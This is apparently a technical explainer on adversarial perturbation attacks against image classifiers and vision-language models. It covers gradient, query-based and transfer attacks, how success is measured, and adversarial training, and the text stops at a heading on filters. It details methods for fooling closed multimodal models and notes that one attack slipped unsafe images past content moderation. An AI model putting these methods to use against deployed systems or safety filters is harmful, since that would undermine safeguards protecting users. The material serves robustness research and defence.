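# Perturbation attacks on machine-learning inputs: noise, image scaling, watermarks and triggers

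## How an input reaches a model and what an attacker can change

A perturbation attack changes a machine-learning model's input to change its output. This change, called the perturbation, may be too faint for a person to notice, such as a shift of a few brightness levels in each pixel of a photograph, or it may be plainly visible, like a logo. Attempts to evade spam filters go back to the early 2000s. For images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing, in 2013, that a tiny alteration can make a neural network mislabel a picture.

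Attackers mostly have ordinary motives. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list getting malware past a scanner, explicit pictures past a filter and advertisements past an ad-blocker. They also list making self-driving cars misread road signs, but say that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm these cars.

### From image file to label

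ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. To classify a photograph of a dog stored as a JPEG file 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high, other software has to turn the file into numbers before the network computes anything.

A JPEG file stores an image as the strengths of cosine waves instead of as pixels. A decoder adds the waves together to produce a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. *SysNoise* (2023) compared four decoders and found that they produced different pixel values from the same file, partly because some libraries use a faster, less precise version of the calculation. In its tests, differences between training and deployment software, in decoding and in later steps, lowered classification accuracy by up to 9.97 per cent with no attacker involved.

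The next step is resizing. For one set of published weights, PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation specifies shrinking the image until its shorter side is 232 pixels, then keeping only the central 224 by 224 square. The dog photograph shrinks to 412 by 232 and then loses almost half its width in the crop, so a logo in its far corner never reaches the network. This reduces about 2.07 million pixels to 50,176. Each remaining pixel is a weighted mixture of pixels in the original, with weights set by a rule called the resampling kernel. The crudest kernel, nearest-neighbour, copies one source pixel without using the ones around it.

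The last preparatory step is normalisation. The software divides every value by 255 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracts a fixed average for that colour and divides by a fixed spread. PyTorch lists an average of 0.485 and a spread of 0.229 for red, so a red value of 128 becomes 0.502 and then 0.074.

The network receives 150,528 such numbers, three for each pixel. In its simplest form a network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a non-linear function. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million of these adjustable numbers. Its final layer yields one score per category, a logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

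$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a classifier has three categories (dog, cat and fox) with logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax converts the logits to 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier's answer is the category with the largest value, which here is dog.

### Loss, gradient and training

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong an output is. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct category. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the picture really shows a dog and 2.17 if it shows a cat.

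The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that went into the loss. If the slope for a red value is 0.5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network.

In training, a program computes the loss on labelled examples and moves each weight a small step against its slope, many times over. The aim is

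$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

where $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights of the model $f$, $\ell$ the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the training data. In use, the weights stay fixed and the model only computes outputs. The backward pass still works, however, and it gives slopes for the pixels as well as for the weights. Anyone who has the weights can leave them alone and adjust the photograph instead, uphill, until the loss is high.

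### The same photograph in a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a projector converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the question. The output is again a softmax, now over a vocabulary of word fragments (tokens), and the model computes one for each token of the answer. An attacker's loss can therefore cover a whole sentence the attacker wants the model to produce.

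Image preparation varies by product. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models divide an image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels, each of which counts as one visual token. On the standard resolution tier, the dog photograph exceeds the limit of 1,568 tokens, so the system shrinks it to 1456 by 819. It then pads the bottom edge to 840, a multiple of 28, as Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* specifies. The result is 52 × 30 = 1,560 patches. Models from Claude 4.7 onwards take the photograph at full size, using 2,691 tokens. OpenAI also keeps the original dimensions by default for GPT-6 Astra, but the low-detail setting shrinks the picture to fit within 512 by 512. Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, uses images of 896 by 896. Its encoder cuts each image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language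 Models* (2026) describes.

Whether an image is resized depends on the model, the setting and the size of the upload. Companies publish resizing rules that are exact to the pixel. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's models receive the file's metadata, so an attack through the image has to work through its pixels.

Training also has more stages than it does for a classifier. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), developers first trained only the projector of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained the whole model on roughly 2.1 trillion more. The data include image–text pairs from the web, too many to check by hand.

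### What an attacker controls and knows

A threat model states what security researchers assume about an attacker's goals, powers and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). When a model has 1,000 categories, an untargeted success can be trivial, such as a German shepherd classified as a Doberman. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives this example and so uses targeted attacks on ImageNet, the dataset that ResNet-50's categories come from.

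*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes control over a finished model's inputs from control over its training data, weights or source code. Someone who uploads a picture to a website controls that one input, while someone who posts pictures that a developer later collects controls a small part of the training data, though perhaps not the labels. A supplier of ready-made models controls their weights. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes attacks that flip a single bit in the memory of a deployed model.

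The four families of attack exploit different stages of the pipeline. Adversarial noise exploits the trained network. The attacker computes a small perturbation by optimisation against a model and adds it to the pixels. An image-scaling attack exploits the resizing step, using an image that shows different content once software shrinks it. Watermarks are either visible logos or faint patterns that carry a message for a matching decoder. They reach the model as part of the picture and act on the features the network has learned to extract. Triggers exploit the way the model is made. An attacker plants a hidden rule, called a backdoor, in the training data or the weights, and a chosen pattern in a later input activates it.

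Attacks range from white-box to black-box, depending on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, which may be probabilities or only the top label. Many black-box attackers train or download a surrogate model, compute the attack on it and try the result on the real target. Carlini and Wagner regard the white-box assumption as realistic for this reason.

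Carlini and colleagues base the same default on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works, apart from a small secret that the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot extract. That secret can be random numbers that the defender draws afresh for each input, but not a fixed vector added to every output, since an attacker can recover the vector by subtraction.

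### The size of a change

Calling a perturbation small requires a measure of its size. For example, an attacker might change the pixel values of a four-pixel grey image from 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80 to 0.23, 0.46, 0.50 and 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences are 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0.

- L-infinity is the largest single difference, regardless of sign: 0.04.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the list of differences: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
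- L0 is the number of pixels that changed: 2.

A perturbation budget caps the size of a perturbation under one norm. The most common budget in image work is an L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, which lets every colour value of every pixel change by up to eight brightness levels. A perturbation that uses the whole budget on a 224 by 224 colour image has an L2 length of about 12.2. Turning one black pixel white has an L2 length of only 1.7 but an L-infinity size of 1, the maximum. Athalye and colleagues average their L2 figures over the number of pixels and Carlini and Wagner do not, so the L2 figures in their two papers are not directly comparable.

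None of the three tracks human perception well, and Carlini and colleagues call threat models of this kind "highly limited". They still defend them, arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. However, robustness within a budget gives no assurance about changes outside it.

### Measures of success, and adaptive attacks

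Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right, which is 80.858 per cent for the ResNet-50 weights above. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker may alter each input within a stated budget. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result, and it depends on which inputs and results are counted. Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and only 300 of those are still labelled correctly after an attack. Robust accuracy is 30 per cent. The success rate is 62.5 per cent if only the 800 photographs the model first got right are counted, and 70 per cent if every wrong answer among the 1,000 is counted.

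Abbasi and colleagues define a trigger's success rate as the probability that an input with the trigger receives the attacker's target label. Read literally, this definition means that a model with no backdoor scores about 10 per cent on a balanced ten-category test, because a tenth of the pictures belong in the target category anyway.

Robust accuracy is harder to measure than the other two. Its definition covers every permitted perturbation, but a tester can try only some, so a published figure is an upper bound. Two attacks that each leave 60 of 100 pictures correctly classified may together leave only 30 if they break mostly different pictures, so Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each picture under the attack that damages it most. Random trials are not a substitute for attacks, because they are unlikely to hit a rare failure that an attacker would search for deliberately. Carlini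 and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing a failure that occurs one time in a billion.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. Tests without one reveal little, because researchers tuned the existing attacks on older defences, and a new defence may stop those attacks without stopping one designed for it. Often the defence only makes the gradient (the slope for each pixel) zero, random or misleading, so a program that follows it fails to find damaging perturbations that still exist. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, cut the success of the attacks then in use from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but Carlini and Wagner wrote new attacks that succeeded every time.

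Another defence resized each incoming image to a random size and added random padding. The model was still 32.8 per cent accurate under the strongest attack its designers tried. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over many random resizings, with a perturbation limit of 0.031.

Designers who test their defences with adaptive attacks may still make those attacks too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that this work could not be automated, which now looks too strong. In *AutoAdvExBench* results from March 2025, the best language-model agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as homework exercises and 9 of 51 in researchers' original code. Fixed sets of attacks are also useful as a minimum standard.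 Croce and Hein ran theirs against more than 50 defended models and, as Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART*, found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

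## Computing adversarial noise and transferring it between models

Random noise rarely changes a classifier's answer, even at the maximum size the perturbation budget allows, but noise of the same size computed from the model's gradients usually does. The two kinds of noise differ only in direction, and a linear model is enough to show why direction matters.

### A linear example

A linear model scores a picture with a weighted sum of its pixel values:

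$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Suppose $n$ is 150,528, the number of values in a 224 by 224 colour picture, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Let $s$ be the dog logit minus the cat logit, which was 2 in the previous section's example. The attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, about 0.0314, on a scale from 0 to 1.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. Each change reduces dog's lead over cat by only 0.0000314, but together the 150,528 changes reduce it by about 4.7, turning a lead of 2 into a deficit of 2.7. If dog and cat are the only options, the probability of dog falls from 88 per cent to 6 per cent.

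If the attacker instead chooses each sign at random, about half the changes raise the lead and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The total shift in the lead has a standard deviation of √150,528 × 0.0000314, or about 0.012. In 95 per cent of trials, the probability of dog stays within 0.3 percentage points of its original value, and erasing the lead would take a shift 164 standard deviations from the average. Both patterns move every value by the same amount, so they have the same L-infinity size and L2 length.

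Matched signs beat random ones by a factor of √n, here 388. The more inputs a model has, the larger this advantage becomes.

### Gradient attacks

A deep network is not linear, but over a short enough distance a linear function approximates it well, and the gradient supplies the weights of that function. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) built an attack on this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method computes

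$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the budget and $\nabla_x\,\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, for the correct label $y$. The program adds $\epsilon$ to each value with a positive slope, subtracts $\epsilon$ from each value with a negative one, and clips anything that falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

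Using only the signs of the slopes, not their sizes, is the best choice for a linear function under an L-infinity budget. Suppose three values have slopes of 0.5, −0.02 and 0.1. Moving all three by the full 0.0314 raises the loss by 0.019. Moving them in proportion to their slopes, with the same maximum, raises it by only 0.016, because the second and third values move by much less than the budget allows. In the paper's best-known example, a change of about one brightness level made the model classify a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

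A single large step relies on the linear approximation over the whole distance. Projected gradient descent, which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

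1. Start at the original picture, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Apply the projection $\Pi$, which returns any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original to the edge of the permitted range. With a budget of 0.0314 and steps of 0.01, a value that starts at 0.500 and rises four times in a row would reach 0.540, so the projection sets it to 0.531.
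4. Repeat, typically between ten and a few hundred times.

For a targeted attack, the program uses the loss for the label the attacker wants and moves downhill instead.

Madry and colleagues compared one-step and many-step attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories. An undefended network was 95.2 per cent accurate on clean pictures. With a budget of 8/255, the one-step attack cut this to 32.7 per cent and the many-step attack to 3.5 per cent. The researchers also restarted the many-step attack from many random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient methods would not do much better. Their purpose was adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked pictures.

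Carlini and Wagner's attack turns the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget and raising the loss, it searches for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that produces a target category $t$:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term measures the size of the change. The second measures how far the target's logit is below the highest of the others. If the logits for dog, cat and fox are 4, 2 and 1 and the target is cat, the second term starts at 2 and reaches zero when cat's logit equals the highest of the others. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the program finds a suitable value by repeated trials. Setting $\kappa$ above zero requires the target's logit to exceed the others by a margin, which makes the result more likely to work on other models. The attack uses logits because softmax probabilities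 very close to 0 or 1 have slopes near zero. Defensive distillation had relied on this effect, though its designers didn't intend it to.

### Attacks that only send queries

An attacker without the weights can still estimate a slope by sending the model two nearly identical pictures and comparing the scores. Doing this for every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture takes 301,056 queries for a single gradient, so practical attacks use fewer. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these attacks by what the target model returns. If it returns scores, ZOO estimates slopes for some of the values, and NES averages over random directions. Square Attack uses scores without estimating slopes, recolouring random squares of the picture and keeping the changes that help. If the model returns only its top label, Boundary Attack starts from a picture that the model already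 labels wrongly and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

Attacks that repeatedly query the target model cost money and involve sending many near-duplicate pictures, which an operator might notice. An attack computed on a surrogate model needs no queries to the target before its first use.

### Why such perturbations exist

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this vulnerability to local linearity, meaning that networks respond to many small changes much as the linear model above does. The success of their one-step attack supports this explanation, since the attack could not work on a function that curved sharply within the perturbation budget. However, the many-step attack lowered accuracy further, from 32.7 to 3.5 per cent, which shows that the linear approximation is loose.

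In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) made the more basic objection that the number of pixels cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because enlarging a picture increases the influence of its own content on the score as well as the attacker's total influence. They also found linear classifiers that do not suffer from the problem. They argued that vulnerability depends on whether the boundary between categories runs close to the real pictures, which happens when a model relies on directions in which those pictures hardly vary.

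This raises the question of why training would produce such a model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave an answer in their title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In their definition, with two categories labelled +1 and −1, a feature is a function $g$ of the picture. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)]$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for each picture:

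$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A feature is predictive but non-robust if it helps predict the label but an attacker can erase or reverse it within the perturbation budget. An example might be a faint texture that accompanies cats in photographs. Training reinforces whatever predicts the label, so a network learns these features along with the shapes that people use.

Researchers gave each CIFAR-10 training picture a small perturbation that made a trained network classify it as a randomly chosen category. They then relabelled each picture to match, so that a dog with cat noise became a "cat", and trained a new network on the result. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network was 63.3 per cent accurate on unaltered photographs, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. In a harder version, every category's pictures received the next category's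 noise and label, so a network that learned from the visible content would consistently misclassify unaltered photographs. The network trained on these pictures was still 43.7 per cent accurate. The noise must therefore have contained patterns that go with the target category in real photographs.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, computed adversarial noise that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A new network trained on those relabelled pictures learned nothing useful about ordinary ones. So some perturbations exploit real regularities in the data, while others exploit quirks of a single network. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to share the regularities but not the quirks, so noise that exploits the regularities is more likely to transfer.

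Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) approached the matter through geometry in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of a picture, many times over, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest wrong answer lies at an L2 distance of

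$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the model misreads 1 per cent of copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The random noise itself has a typical length of 38.8 in a 224 by 224 colour picture, so the error lies about 167 times closer to the original than the noisy copies do. To push the nearest error out to a distance of just 1, a developer would have to cut the error rate under noise to about one copy in 10²³.

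Real boundaries are not perfectly flat, but the distances that Ford and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models were close to this prediction. Their result explains much of why adversarial noise exists. An image can be changed in so many directions that a classifier with ordinary error rates on noisy images will also make errors on images very close to clean ones. The formula does not explain what patterns the errors contain or why two models would share them. The account by Ilyas and colleagues has better support on those questions.

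### Transfer to closed vision-language models

GPT, Claude and Gemini return text to outside users but no gradients. Their answers are also open-ended, so an attacker has no fixed list of labels to aim for. Current attacks avoid both problems by targeting the features that image encoders compute.

An encoder summarises a picture as a vector of several hundred numbers. CLIP, a widely used family of encoders that anyone can download, comes from training on captioned pictures, so that a picture and a fitting caption receive similar vectors. The attacker picks a source picture, such as a dog, and a target picture, such as a street market. A program then looks for a perturbation of the dog that brings its vectors close to those of the market in $M$ surrogate encoders at once:

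$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[1-\cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\,f_m(x_{\text{target}})\big)\Big]$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A person still sees a dog in the altered image. A closed model has its own encoder, but if that encoder relies on similar features, its language model receives something close to a description of a market.

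Making a model describe a chosen scene is harder than making it describe an image wrongly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, tested their attack, MPCAttack, for both goals on four closed models. On average, it changed the description in 90.6 per cent of cases but produced the target's content in only 63.4 per cent.

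*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes IAU-FOA, one of the most recent attacks. It is essentially projected gradient descent with features in place of labels. It takes 300 steps of one brightness level each and stays within an L-infinity budget of 16/255, twice the usual figure. The surrogates are three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 (which was trained on images without captions) and InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model.

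Two additions account for most of the attack's improvement. At each step, the program averages the gradient over five copies of the picture with random colour shifts and different brightness levels, from a quarter to four times the original. This discourages noise that works only under one exact rendering. The program also matches parts of the picture, not just the whole. It sorts the patch vectors into ten groups, then uses optimal transport to pair the source's groups with the target's so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. A pairing counts for less when a group has no good counterpart. In a trial on 100 image pairs and six closed models, the full attack succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time, against 67.5 per cent without the altered copies and 69.2 per cent without the patch matching.

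In August 2026 Jia and colleagues ran the attack against five newer closed models, with 1,000 image pairs for each. It succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time on average. The rates were 81.2 per cent on Gemini 3.7 Flash, 75.6 on Claude Opus 5, 61.4 on GPT-5.6 Sol, 59.6 on GPT-5.6 Terra and 55.7 on GPT-5.6 Luna. MPCAttack had the highest average of the older methods, at 45.2 per cent. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra.

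To judge each attempt, they had the target model describe both the attacked picture and the target picture in at most 25 words. A second model, GPT-4o, then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.5 or more counted as a success. Prior similarity between the source and target pictures explains little of the result, since their average CLIP similarity was 0.475 in successful attacks and 0.466 in failed ones on the six closed models of the main comparison.

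### Evidence for shared features

If transfer depends on features that many encoders share, noise fitted to several encoders should transfer better than noise fitted to one. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack, FRA-Attack, uses three CLIP encoders. With the same 16/255 budget and a similarity above 0.5, it succeeded on 76.8 per cent of pairs against Claude Opus 4.6 and 44.5 per cent against GPT-5.4. With a single encoder, the figures fell to 23 and 6 per cent.

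The choice of layer also matters. Nie and colleagues compared how layers of two CLIP encoders and two open vision-language models arrange the same 1,000 pictures. Some pairs of late layers matched more closely than the final layers, which earlier attacks had mostly used alone. They built O-Attack on a block of late layers. With identical surrogates, it averaged 77.1 per cent on ten frontier models, against 36.2 for M-Attack and 44.0 for FOA-Attack, the predecessor of IAU-FOA.

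Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. Their program picks intermediate layers whose gradients point in roughly the same direction as the surrogates' collective gradient. Without this selection, the attack's average success rate on five models fell from 81.4 to 62.8 per cent.

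Yuan and colleagues also argue, with weaker support, that the fine-grained part of a surrogate's gradient is mostly specific to that surrogate, so their program filters it out before each step. The filter added about five percentage points on GPT-5.4 and four on Claude Opus 4.6, but subtracted two on Gemini 3 Flash.

These results fit the account by Ilyas and colleagues but do not prove it. The companies do not publish the designs of their image encoders, so outside researchers cannot check whether the encoders use the same features.

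### How the success criterion shapes the headline figure

Yuan and colleagues scored the same attack at four similarity thresholds, and its success rate varied considerably with the threshold. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 pairs that counted as successes at each threshold.

| Similarity threshold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4 | 94.2 | 84.4 |
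| 0.5 | 44.5 | 76.8 | 50.8 |
| 0.7 | 26.8 | 58.5 | 32.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 4.0 |

Changing only the threshold for counting an attack as successful greatly changed the success rate. Across all nine closed models and reasoning modes tested, the rate ranged from 72.3 to 94.2 per cent at the lowest threshold and from 3.3 to 15.0 per cent at the highest.

The judge is instructed to give 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but are not highly similar, 0.5 to 0.7 to those that have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details, and 1 to those that are nearly identical in meaning. IAU-FOA's average of 66.7 per cent therefore means that the model named roughly the right subject two times in three. It doesn't show that the model's descriptions matched the target picture in full. This is enough for someone who wants a filter to mistake a weapon for a plate of food,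 but the stricter thresholds are more relevant to someone who needs the model to report a particular brand or number.

A threshold of 0.9 may be too strict for most purposes, since a model can describe the same picture in two ways that differ in detail. Yuan and colleagues do not report how two descriptions of the same unaltered picture score, which would show the highest success rate a perfect attack could reach. Their tables also omit unaltered source pictures, which would show the success rate with no attack at all. That rate is not always zero. AttackVLM, an older attack, scored at most 1 per cent on every closed model at the 0.5 threshold, but it scored 16 per cent on Gemma 3, and 10 per cent even at 0.9. Gemma probably gives similar descriptions of some unrelated pictures, and the judge counts these as successes.

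The highest recent success rate, 97 per cent on GPT-5, comes from the loosest threshold. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, count any similarity of 0.3 or more as a success. Their attack, VISTA, hides parts of the source picture, asks the target model about each version, and concentrates the noise where hiding something changes the answers most. It used 121 queries per picture. But the descriptions mentioned or implied all three of the target's keywords in only 22 per cent of cases, and at least two in 39 per cent. People who checked 300 results agreed with the judge 93.7 per cent of the time, which supports the judge's reading of the descriptions but does not show whether 0.3 is a sensible threshold.

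Their comparison with earlier attacks also needs care, because VISTA's large advantage on Claude is doubtful. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 70 per cent for VISTA on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 20 per cent for FOA-Attack. Yuan and colleagues measured 82.2 per cent for FOA-Attack on the same model, at the same threshold and with the same budget. The gap of 62 percentage points is too large to be chance, even though the lower figure rests on only 100 pairs. It must come from a difference in set-up, possibly the different sets of surrogates the two groups used.

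Results also depend on which pictures are tested. IAU-FOA's 85.5 per cent on six closed models came from a trial of 100 pairs. On 1,000 pairs, it averaged 75.0 per cent on the same models. Two older attacks also scored about ten points higher on the smaller set, so those 100 pairs were probably easier.

The perturbation budget matters at least as much as any of this. In a trial on three closed models, FRA-Attack succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time with a budget of 4/255, 28.3 per cent with 8/255, 60.0 per cent with 16/255 and 80.0 per cent with 32/255. At 8/255, the usual budget for classifiers, most attempts to transfer to closed models still fail. A change of 16/255 can show as grain in smooth areas such as sky, so it is not always imperceptible.

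### Newer models

Several groups have rerun MPCAttack, so its results give a rough record of how closed models have changed. The table shows its targeted success rate in per cent. The groups did not use identical pictures or judges, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Developer | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 78.4; GPT-5: 88.0 | GPT-4o: 87.9; GPT-5.4: 38.3 | GPT-5.4: 39.0; GPT-5.6 Sol: 31.5 |
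| Anthropic | Claude 3.5: 8.2 | Claude 4.6: 67.1; Claude 4.7: 72.4 | Claude Opus 4.8: 72.4; Claude Opus 5: 68.3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0: 78.9 | Gemini 2.5: 72.9; Gemini 3.1: 62.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 67.3; Gemini 3.7 Flash: 71.3 |

OpenAI's models became much harder to attack with this method after GPT-5, while Anthropic's went from nearly immune to among the easiest targets. The vulnerability of Google's models has changed little. The change in Claude could be due to a new image encoder that happens to resemble CLIP more closely, but this is a guess. Wang and colleagues also found no steady improvement in robustness. Their own attack succeeded on 69.2 per cent of pairs against Claude 4.6 and 76.5 per cent against Claude 4.7.

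OpenAI's gain in robustness also looks smaller against newer attacks. IAU-FOA raised the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 from 39.0 to 67.2 per cent, and on GPT-5.6 Sol from 31.5 to 61.4 per cent. A low success rate for an older attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, just as it was weak evidence for the classifier defences that later attacks broke.

Letting a model reason for longer does little to protect it from adversarial noise. When Yuan and colleagues switched reasoning on, FRA-Attack's success rate rose from 44.5 to 46.1 per cent on GPT-5.4 and fell from 76.8 to 74.0 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the noise corrupts the encoder's output, and that later reasoning cannot recover the lost image information. Nie and colleagues likewise found that more reasoning did not reliably protect models and sometimes strengthened the attack's effect.

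Computing the noise takes little compute. Wang and colleagues measured 109 seconds per picture for their own attack and 85 for MPCAttack on Nvidia A100 processors, which anyone can rent. The attacker has to repeat the computation for each picture unless a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many pictures, is enough. Nie and colleagues report that O-Attack got unsafe images past content moderation.

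## Defences against adversarial noise

A defender can train a model on attacked pictures, filter or inspect each picture before the model uses it, or have the model classify many noisy copies of a picture and take the most common answer, which allows a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Training on attacked pictures has held up best, but the most robust published CIFAR-10 model still gets about a quarter of the test pictures wrong under attack. Most filters and detectors have failed once attackers designed attacks to get around them.

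### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could produce within the budget $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The maximisation inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation outside is the trainer's. In 2017 Madry and colleagues solved the two together by alternating between them:

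1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and shift each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Run projected gradient descent against the model's current weights. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of two brightness levels each and a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, keeping the correct labels.
4. Move the weights a small step against the slope of that loss, then start again with a new batch.

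Suppose the attack cuts the probability of "dog" for a dog photograph from 84 to 5 per cent. The loss rises from 0.17 to 3.0, and the program updates the weights to reduce the higher loss. After the weights change, the old noise may no longer raise the loss the most, so the program has to compute new noise for each update.

Step 4 treats the noise as fixed, although the worst noise depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the worst noise is found exactly. Neural networks meet neither condition, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily in the experiments.

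The adversarially trained network was 87.3 per cent accurate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 45.8 per cent accurate under a 20-step attack. The same design with ordinary training had scored 95.2 and 3.5 per cent. Noise computed on a surrogate with ordinary training barely reduced the robust network's accuracy, to 86.0 per cent. Noise from a second adversarially trained copy reduced it to 64.2 per cent, so a surrogate is much more useful to an attacker if it was trained the same way as the target.

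Adversarial training needs a strong enough attack and a large enough network. When Madry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack at this budget, the network learned to handle that attack's narrow range of patterns but had no resistance to the many-step attack. Very small networks trained against the many-step attack gave every picture the same label. A robust model needs a more complicated boundary than one that only separates the examples, because the boundary has to stay clear of a box of possible pictures around each example.

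Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into running the attack inside the training loop. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. They used TRADES, a common variant that minimises the sum of the loss on the clean picture and a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. Giving the penalty more weight increases robustness but lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

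### Filters and hidden gradients

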